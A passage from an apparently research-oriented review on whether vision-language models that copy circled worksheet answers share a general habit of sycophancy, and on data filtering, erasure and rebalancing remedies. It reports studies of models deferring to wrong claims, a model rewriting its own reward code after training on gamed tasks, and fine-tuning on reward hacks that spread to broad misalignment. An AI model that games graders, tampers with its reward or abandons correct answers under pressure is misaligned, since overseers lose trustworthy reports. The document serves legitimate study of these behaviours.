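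When the claim came with the question, simply stating the wrong answer got models to accept it 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for claiming authority and 39.8% for saying that other people agreed. So models don't need much social pressure to accept a wrong answer, which makes it more believable that an anonymous circle could have a similar effect. However, a model may take a bare statement as a fact the user wants it to use, and a circle suggests this less clearly.

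The wrong claims also affected the models' reasoning, not just their final answers. When Islam and colleagues put back the reasoning a model had written without pressure, 79.2% of its wrong answers on the mathematics questions became right again.

### Whether different pressures go together

The best evidence for a general habit of deference comes from medicine. In *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models 5,000 questions about medical images, then put pressure on them to change the answers they had got right. The seven kinds of pressure included correction by an expert, appeals to emotion and claims that colleagues agreed. Models gave up an average of 26.7% to 80.3% of their correct answers across the seven kinds, depending on the model.

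Models that were more susceptible to authority also tended to be more susceptible to expert correction, and those more susceptible to emotional appeals tended to be more susceptible to claims of consensus. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared tendency to comply. But susceptibility to mimicry, the most effective pressure overall, was partly separate from the rest. All seven pressures were messages in words, so the correlations don't show that models susceptible to them also tend to follow a mark without words on a page.

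One model shows why the studies are hard to compare. Claude 3 Haiku gave up 96.6% of its correct medical answers after an expert's correction. In Lim and Lee's experiment, marks had a modest effect on Claude Haiku's answers to exam questions but sometimes a very large one on its answers to social questions. Whether Haiku is evidence for a general habit of deference or against it depends on which result one uses.

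PENDULUM has a design that would make such comparisons easier. For this benchmark, Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, wrote 2,003 questions about 751 images, many of them puzzles, camouflaged objects or confusing perspectives. They ask each question without a hint, with a user's statement that points to the right answer, and with one that points to a wrong answer. They then calculate a model's "swing":

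S = |accuracy with right hint − accuracy with no hint| + |accuracy with wrong hint − accuracy with no hint|.

Suppose a model scores 70% without a hint, 85% with the right one and 40% with a wrong one. Its swing is 15 + 30 = 45 points, the same as its accuracy gap of 85 − 40. The two measures are always equal when right hints help and wrong hints hurt, so researchers could replace the user's statement with a circle and compare the two numbers directly. Rahman and colleagues found that hints affected some current models much more than others, but they did not test marks.

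### Trusting text over the image

Models may also defer to text that nobody presents as an opinion. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 5,500 questions about images. Each question came with a short text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or was irrelevant. The prompt warned that the text might contain mistakes.

Deng and colleagues looked at questions where a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. They then gave it both and calculated its text preference ratio:

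TPR = p(text) / [p(text) + p(image)],

where p(text) is the share of questions on which the model kept its text-based answer, and p(image) is the share on which it kept its image-based one. A ratio of 50% means that the model favoured neither. The ratios below are for texts that supported a wrong answer. For the websites, these were pages whose code contained a misleading brand name.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Websites |
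|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

The models' ranking was fairly stable across the four tasks. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o always followed wrong text least, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B always followed it most or nearly the most. This looks like a general trait, but each model's ratio also varied widely with the task. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B followed 3% of the misleading text on websites and 70% on mathematics problems.

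Question difficulty probably explains part of this. Six of the ten models trusted text most on the mathematics problems, and those same six were also least accurate on these problems when given only the image. A stable ranking of the models could arise in the same way, if weaker models defer more on every task because they are less sure of their answers.

Trusting text over images also differs somewhat from following marks, because a mark is part of the image. If a model gives too much weight to text, typing "someone has circled C" should affect it more than showing it the circle. Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias toward text arises because models train on much more pure text than image data, a cause that would be unrelated to worksheets.

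### Both habits in the same models

No published study seems to have measured mark-following and deference to users separately in enough models to tell whether they go together. Rahimiakbar and colleagues come closest. They tested the same four models on the same questions, first with marks endorsing a wrong answer and then with a written hint added that endorsed the same wrong answer. They measured how often each model chose that answer on questions it had got right without any cue.

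| Model | Polygons: marks | Polygons: marks and hint | Photographs: marks | Photographs: marks and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 19 of 68 | 57 of 68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 0 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 31 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 12 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
| Gemma3-4B | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 8 of 26 | 24 of 26 |

Qwen3.5 resisted best in every column, which is weak evidence that resistance is a general trait, because two unrelated rankings of four models will agree on the most resistant one a quarter of the time. The rankings also aren't independent, since the marks were still present when the researchers added the hint. Results with the hint alone would make a fairer comparison.

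On the photographs, adding the hint had a much larger effect than the marks alone. Three of the models followed marks about 30% of the time, but they followed the marks and hint together between 66% and 92% of the time. Models with similar mark-following scores can therefore respond very differently to a written suggestion.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested several cues on the same models, but they did not report whether models with a large accuracy gap for one cue had a large gap for another. Their results on the two photograph collections with built-in associations allow a rough check. Across the 12 models, the gap from a bird's background and the gap from a celebrity's gender have a correlation of about −0.30. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.33. This result gives no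 sign of a general weakness for shortcuts, and it does not bear on deference because neither cue is an answer that someone supplied.

A test would need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5, and more if many came from the same developers. Each model should answer the same questions with a circle on an option, with a user suggesting that option, and with neither. Researchers should then compare models that were equally confident without a cue, so that a difference in ability isn't mistaken for a difference in deference. They would also have to decide how much deference is reasonable. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's statement can be valid evidence, so changing an answer because of it isn't always sycophancy.

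### Reasons to doubt a single trait

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains, which is called acquiescence bias. A model that accepted anything put to it should do the same. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested for this bias in five language models, using nine sets of questions, mostly about legal texts. One version of a question might ask whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

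In English, none of the five models leaned towards agreement. For example, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when the question offered both, but gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times when the question asked only about the first. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards answering "no", regardless of what that answer means. The English counts can be explained at least as well by a tendency to reject the statement. When asked whether they *disagreed* that a clause was valid, all five models answered "yes" more often than their choices in the two-option version would imply.

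Both explanations count against a general habit of agreeing, but neither helps much in predicting how a model treats circled answers. The question "Is this clause valid?" mentions a possible answer without suggesting that anyone has chosen it. A model could easily answer no to such questions and still trust an option that someone has circled.

Research on what happens inside models is more relevant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, their main experiments used only questions that the model could answer on its own. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and calculated a direction for each behaviour:

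w = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it.

Adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting one should weaken it. If all three behaviours had the same cause, changing one would change the others. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for agreeing with false claims changed how often the model agreed with them by 16.6 points, averaged over layers. The largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction for flattery changed flattery by 38.8 points and another behaviour by up to 7.9.

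In the first layers, the directions for agreeing with something true and agreeing with something false were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The models seem to represent agreement in general before they distinguish the two kinds. A circled answer could feed into the same early signal, but nobody seems to have tested this.

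Models also differ internally, and even two forms of giving in to a user can share a mechanism in one model but not in another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on matters of fact with giving in on matters of opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the internal directions for the two behaviours had a similarity of 0.84, and either could control both behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11, and each direction was much less effective at controlling the other behaviour.

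Researchers could use the same method for marks by calculating a direction from cases where a vision-language model follows a circle around a wrong answer and cases where it doesn't, then subtracting that direction while a user pushes a wrong answer. If the model then accepted the user's answer less often, the two habits would share a mechanism, at least in that model. This wouldn't show how the model acquired them.

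### Whether training in one habit produces others

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the models became broadly misaligned on open questions about power, harm and social views. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

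However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven across questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) predicted much of this unevenness from how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts that lay further away drew less harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

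The format of the data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, without changing the content. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

If deference spreads in the same way, a habit learned from scanned worksheets should extend most to other marks on exam pages, less to a typed note about a circled answer, and least to a conversation where the user states an opinion. Researchers could test this order directly, but the evidence so far is about harmful answers, not deference.

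In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for gaming a series of tasks, from echoing a user's political views to falsifying a checklist. When they then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts. Because the training also rewarded much worse behavior than sycophancy, the result doesn't show that sycophancy alone would lead to tampering.

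In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 1,000 examples of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as filling a text with the words a grader would look for. The models went on to exploit other grading methods, and GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Copying a circled answer is a similar shortcut, but the assistant in their examples openly exploits the grader, whereas a reply copied from a correctly circled answer looks the same as one from a model that solved the question.

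How a model generalizes seems to depend a great deal on what its training examples imply about the assistant. In one of Betley and colleagues' control experiments, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned.

Pretraining can also have such effects, at least when the documents are about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

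On a scanned worksheet, a pupil or teacher has circled C, and the accompanying text gives C as the answer. The page doesn't show how an assistant behaves or describe an AI system, so a model can learn from it that circled answers are reliable without learning anything about how an assistant should treat people. The experiments on harmful fine-tuning therefore give little reason to expect marked pages in pretraining to make a model more sycophantic.

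Post-training is a more likely route from mark-following to other kinds of deference. A developer might turn a marked page into an example in which a user uploads the page and asks for the solution, and the assistant gives the circled answer. This example shows how an assistant behaves, in a format close to that of real conversations. But the assistant's answer is correct, and nothing in the text shows that the assistant took it from the circle.

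The worksheet experiment proposed earlier could, with little extra work, test whether mark-following spreads to deference toward users. After training one copy of a model on blank pages, one on correct marks and one on random marks, researchers could measure how often each accepts a user's wrong claim. If the copy trained on correct marks did so more often than both of the others, the habit would have spread. Researchers should also test the opposite direction by training a model to accept users' claims in text and then showing it circled answers. If this increased mark-following, the habit could arise without training on marked pages.

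### Preference training as a common cause

Models might follow marks and defer to users because the same post-training rewarded both. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people, and the preference models trained to imitate human judgments, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

Something similar could happen with worksheets. If a page has C circled, a rater who can't solve the question may prefer a reply that gives C to one that gives B. Preference training on such choices would teach the model to follow marks, even if its pretraining data contained no marked pages. No one appears to have tested whether raters behave this way.

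Models show some deference even before they are trained on human preferences. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts in which users described themselves and their views before asking a question. The largest models tended to give the answer that matched those views. Models that had only been pretrained did so about as much as models trained on human preferences.

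Yang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, whose newer studies of text models are described at the start, mostly agree that deference begins before preference training. The main exception is dropping an answer because the user objects. MM-SY measures this behavior, so preference training could explain some of its results.

Comparing finished models can't show whether preference training causes both mark-following and deference to users. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model's alignment training predicts its resistance to pressure better than its size does, but their models also differ in their language models, image encoders and data. A better test would compare versions of one vision-language model saved just before and just after preference training, giving both the same pre-marked questions and the same wrong claims from users. If preference training caused both habits, both should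 be much stronger in the later version. If only the response to users changed, the model would have learned to follow marks earlier.

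## Filtering, repairing and balancing the data

Developers can remove marked pages, clean them, add other pages to offset them, or retrain the finished model. Researchers have tried most of these repairs on related problems, but nobody will know how well any of them works on marked pages until someone runs the worksheet experiment proposed earlier.

### Removing pages

The best-known image filters of this kind target printed text. Lin and colleagues removed every image in which software found any. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, tried to be more selective. They sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand and found that in about 40% of them, text in the image matched the caption. In about half of those, nothing else in the image did. Their filter works in four steps:

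1. A detector finds where the text is, without reading it.
2. The program paints over the text in the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. CLIP scores how well the painted image matches the original caption.
4. The program drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores and keeps the rest in their original form.

This raised a CLIP-style model's accuracy on ImageNet from 26.3% to 32.5% with the same amount of training, starting from a pool of 64 million image-caption pairs. A filter that removed images whose text overlapped with the caption reached 29.1% and took about ten times as much compute to run, because it involved recognizing the text in the images.

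T-MARS filtered imprecisely. Among the 500 hand-sorted pairs, it removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched the caption, but also 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the picture matched, and 76 of 234 ordinary pictures with no text.

A worksheet is almost all text. Painting over the text leaves blank paper and perhaps a pencil circle, which would match few captions, so T-MARS would probably discard most worksheets, marked or unmarked. A better filter would use the paint-out test suggested at the start and remove a page only if hiding the answer mark made the accompanying text much harder for a partly trained model to predict.

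Filtering out marked pages requires a classifier that can detect marks, and marked pages are probably rare. Suppose a million images include 1,000 marked pages, and the classifier detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other images. Filtering would then remove 900 marked pages and 9,990 unmarked images, or about 11 unmarked images for every marked page.

The false alarms would fall disproportionately on blank worksheets, which look much more like marked pages than holiday photographs do. Losing 1% of a web corpus hardly matters overall, but if the million images included 20,000 blank exercise pages and nearly all the false alarms fell on them, the filter would discard about half of those pages.

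Filtering in stages helps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms, which cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then examined the rest. For the last phase of training, the list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 5.0%.

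An image filter could start with a program that uses little compute to pick out anything resembling a page of questions. Suppose it passes 50,000 of the million images, including 950 of the marked pages. If the second classifier has the same error rates as before, it catches 855 marked pages and discards only about 490 clean images. But its error rates would probably be worse, because every image it receives looks like a worksheet.

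O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs (roughly 2,900 GPU-hours). Tice and colleagues estimate that training one model of the same size takes about 20,000 GPU-hours.

### Whether filtering changes behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on the biology that the filter targeted and showed no loss of other abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material.

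But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it successfully. This suggests that filtering may work poorly for marked pages, because a circled answer is also information in the prompt. If a model learned from text to accept supplied answers, filtering images would not remove that habit.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Mark-following is a tendency, but it also involves a fairly specific regularity, that circled answers are usually right, which a model might find mainly on marked pages.

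Tice and colleagues got more encouraging results. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered their models' rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so filtering can change a tendency. Their blocklist flagged a large share of the pretraining documents, 9.3%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, as described earlier, although they made up only about 1% of the training text.

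The difference also persisted after both models went through identical post-training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the model trained on unfiltered data chose it 34% of the time. If marks have a similar effect, developers can't count on post-training to undo what a model learned from marked pages, and they may get better results from adding suitable pages than from removing misleading ones.

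### Erasing the marks

Erasing a mark keeps the question, and software for this already exists because schools can use clean copies of old exams to let pupils try the same questions again. For *EnsExam* (2023), Huang and colleagues collected 545 images of exam papers, prepared a version of each without the handwriting, and trained a network to produce the clean version. The network estimates which pixels belong to pen strokes so that it can remove them precisely, and it outperformed earlier methods on these papers.

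A network trained to erase handwriting may miss answer marks such as a printed asterisk or a yellow highlight, and a circle that touches the printed letter is harder to remove cleanly than a word in the margin. *DeepEraser* (2024) describes a more flexible tool that takes an image and a mask showing the area to erase. Its examples include educational material with hand-drawn masks. In a data pipeline, the program that finds marks could draw the masks, so developers could erase a pupil's circle and keep the working.

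However, the erasure may become a new cue. Yoshimatsu, Takezaki and Uchida (*Inverse Scene Text Removal*, 2025) erased text from photographs with DeepEraser and another recent tool, then trained networks to look for traces of the erasure.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether an image has had text erased | 93% to 99.9% correct |
| Outline the erased areas | Average overlap of about 0.7 |
| Read the erased text | About 2% correct |

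The overlap is the area the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

The last row is reassuring for written answers, because an answer such as "carbon dioxide" on a blank line probably can't be recovered. But on a multiple-choice question, a model doesn't need to read any writing, so a faint trace of the circle around option C reveals the answer just as the circle did.

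These were photographs of things like shop signs, and the networks often missed very small areas, so the traces on a white page might be harder to find. But Yoshimatsu and colleagues needed only 2,199 erased images to train their detectors, and a vision-language model might be trained on millions of repaired pages.

Retouching by hand isn't a complete solution either. *OTR* (2025) examined a standard collection of photographs from which people had erased the text, and found that areas far from the text had changed too. On average, these changes were equivalent to a tenth of the pixels shifting by about 2.5% of the brightness range. Image compression caused some of them.

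The simplest precaution is to run the eraser around all four options on every page, including pages that never had marks. The traces would remain, but they would no longer indicate an answer. This requires about four times as much erasing per question.

### Rewriting pages as clean questions

Developers already turn many exercises into clean questions and solutions, as described earlier. If they also discard the original image, they lose the mark along with the handwriting, the crossed-out attempts and the teacher's corrections.

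The model that does the rewriting can introduce its own errors. *MathDoc* tests models on 3,609 questions from real high-school mathematics exams, including some that are illegible. Models such as Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted questions well overall, but they consistently failed to reject the illegible ones and instead produced confident, invalid output. A pipeline that relied on them could add many questions to a corpus that look clean but never appeared in any exam.

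The source of the recorded answer matters even more. If the rewriting model copies the circled option, 18% of the clean solutions will be wrong in the running example, where marks are right 82% of the time. Because rewriting removes the circle, nobody can tell which solutions to doubt.

A safer method is to paint out the mark, have a model solve the question several times, and keep the question only if the attempts agree. This takes several model runs per page and discards many of the hardest questions, which are often the most useful for training.

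### Adding pages with wrong marks

Developers could also leave the marked pages alone and add others on which the mark is on a wrong option but the solution is correct. In the example, the mark is right on 82 of every 100 marked pages. To bring that down to 25%, which is chance for four options, those 82 pages must become a quarter of the total. The total is then 82/0.25 = 328, so developers have to add 228 pages. In general, the added pages make up a share of the final set equal to

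1 − c/r,

where r is how often the original marks are right and c is the chance level. Here it is 1 − 0.25/0.82, or about 70%. Slightly more of the final pages, 75%, have a wrong mark, because 18 of the original 100 already did.

Most of the benefit comes well before that point. The last column of the table shows how much a mark lowers the loss for a model that can't solve the question.

| Wrong-marked pages added per 100 | Marks that are right | Loss saved per page (nats) |
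|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.717 |
| 17 | 70% | 0.446 |
| 64 | 50% | 0.144 |
| 105 | 40% | 0.054 |
| 228 | 25% | 0 |

Adding 64 pages cuts the reward for copying by 80% per page, or by about two-thirds over the whole set, because the set is larger. An ideal model would then replace its own answer with a circled one only if it gave its own answer a probability below 50%. Adding more than 228 pages would be a mistake, because a mark would become evidence against the option it was on.

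Marking options at random is much less efficient than marking wrong ones. Even lowering the rate to 30% would take 1,040 randomly marked pages per 100 originals.

The average can also be misleading. If a program drew all the wrong marks in the same neat red and the original marks were in pencil, a model could learn to discount red circles but still treat pencil marks as signs of a correct answer. The added marks therefore have to look like the real ones, and each type of page needs its own balance. Of the 228 added pages in the example, 108 would be student work and 120 would be answer keys with wrong answers. The fake answer keys are hard to justify because they would teach a model to ignore answer keys, and a user who uploads one usually wants the model to rely on it.

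Adding pages late in training might be enough. Tice and colleagues got most of the improvement by adding their documents only during the last 10% of pretraining, so a developer could try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Their method lowered average performance on seven standard tests by at most four percentage points.

Adding data worked less well for O'Brien and colleagues. They mixed in biology texts that a model had rewritten to be false, to try to disrupt any remaining dangerous knowledge. This did no better than filtering alone, and further training on these texts often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material. Wrongly marked worksheets should be less risky, because the solution the model learns to predict is still true, but this result is a good reason to test a small batch first.

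### Labelling who made the mark

The main objection to removing or erasing marks, which the BLIP results raised, is that models need practice reading marks to process forms or grade quizzes.

Labels that give both the pupil's answer and the correct one could preserve the skill. If the text paired with a page reads "A pupil circled C. The correct answer is B," a model has to find the circle and solve the question to predict both sentences. When the pupil was right, both sentences give the same letter, so the model can copy it without solving the question. Pages with pupils' mistakes are therefore the most valuable to keep.

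Some small datasets already separate marks in this way. *HANS* (2026) pairs images of students' written answers with transcriptions that leave out whatever the student deleted. It also outlines the erased and crossed-out areas pixel by pixel. *A Dataset of Digitized Student Examination Papers, Answer Keys, and Manual Evaluations* covers 50 students' papers from a data science exam with 20 multiple-choice and 15 short-answer questions. It includes the answer key and scans of the papers before and after an examiner annotated them, so comparing the two versions shows which marks are the examiner's.

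These collections are far too small for pretraining, but they could help train a classifier to label larger ones. The classifier wouldn't have to be very accurate. If it recognised every answer key in the example but mistook a tenth of the student work for answer keys, the marks labelled as coming from a key would still be right 96% of the time.

A model learns from labels whose marks to follow, but it still follows marks. Even the ideal model in the earlier example gives pupils' circles some weight. Uploaded photographs also have no label, so the model has to work out who made the mark from the ink, the handwriting or a heading. Labelling seems most useful when combined with added mistakes. Developers could balance the student work so that a pupil's circle has no value as evidence, and leave the answer keys as they are.

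### Training the model afterwards

A developer who can't change the pretraining data can still fine-tune the finished model. Wei and colleagues proposed fine-tuning text models on synthetic examples to reduce sycophancy. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried fine-tuning vision-language models for the same purpose in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, and found that it had a side effect.

The first step was plain fine-tuning on examples in which the user suggests something misleading and the model still answers correctly. The next was to measure how often a model gave up a right answer when the user was wrong, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when the user was right.

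| Model | Training | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| | Plain | 0.55% | 6.2% |
| | Reflective | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| | Plain | 0.55% | 2.2% |
| | Reflective | 6.6% | 25.2% |

Plain fine-tuning nearly eliminated the sycophancy, but mostly by making the models keep their first answer whatever the user said. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned another shortcut. The same could easily happen with worksheets. A model fine-tuned only on pages where the circled answer is wrong may learn to ignore all circles, or to avoid circled options, and then disregard a teacher's correction.

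In the reflective method, the model describes the image in words, considers whether the user's suggestion is misleading or a genuine correction, and only then answers. The middle step matters most for accepting corrections, and without it Qwen2-VL accepted only 10.2% of them. Training on 30,000 examples took about four hours on four GPUs, far less than pretraining takes. But the trained model answers more slowly because it writes more, taking 7 minutes 39 seconds instead of 2 minutes 9 seconds to answer 1,200 questions.

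Asking an untrained model to follow the same steps takes even less work, but with those instructions Qwen2-VL lost 35.1% of its right answers, almost three times as many as with no instructions.

Pi and colleagues tested users' opinions on yes-or-no questions, not answer marks. Applied unchanged to worksheets, the first step could also do harm, because the description would probably include "C is circled", turning the mark into text, which many models trust too much. It would make more sense to train the model to solve the question first, then say which option is marked and who probably marked it, and then compare its own answer with the marked one. The training pages should include right and wrong marks by both pupils and teachers.

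Fixes made this late may not last. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the effect of filtering lasted. A company that fine-tunes a repaired model on its own documents might undo the repair in the same way without noticing.

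Whichever repair developers choose, they should test for stubbornness as well as mark-following. They can easily adapt Pi and colleagues' two measures by counting how often a model changes a right answer because of a pupil's wrong circle and how often it corrects a wrong answer when shown the official key. They should also check that the model can still detect the marks, as in the tests of pre-marked options.
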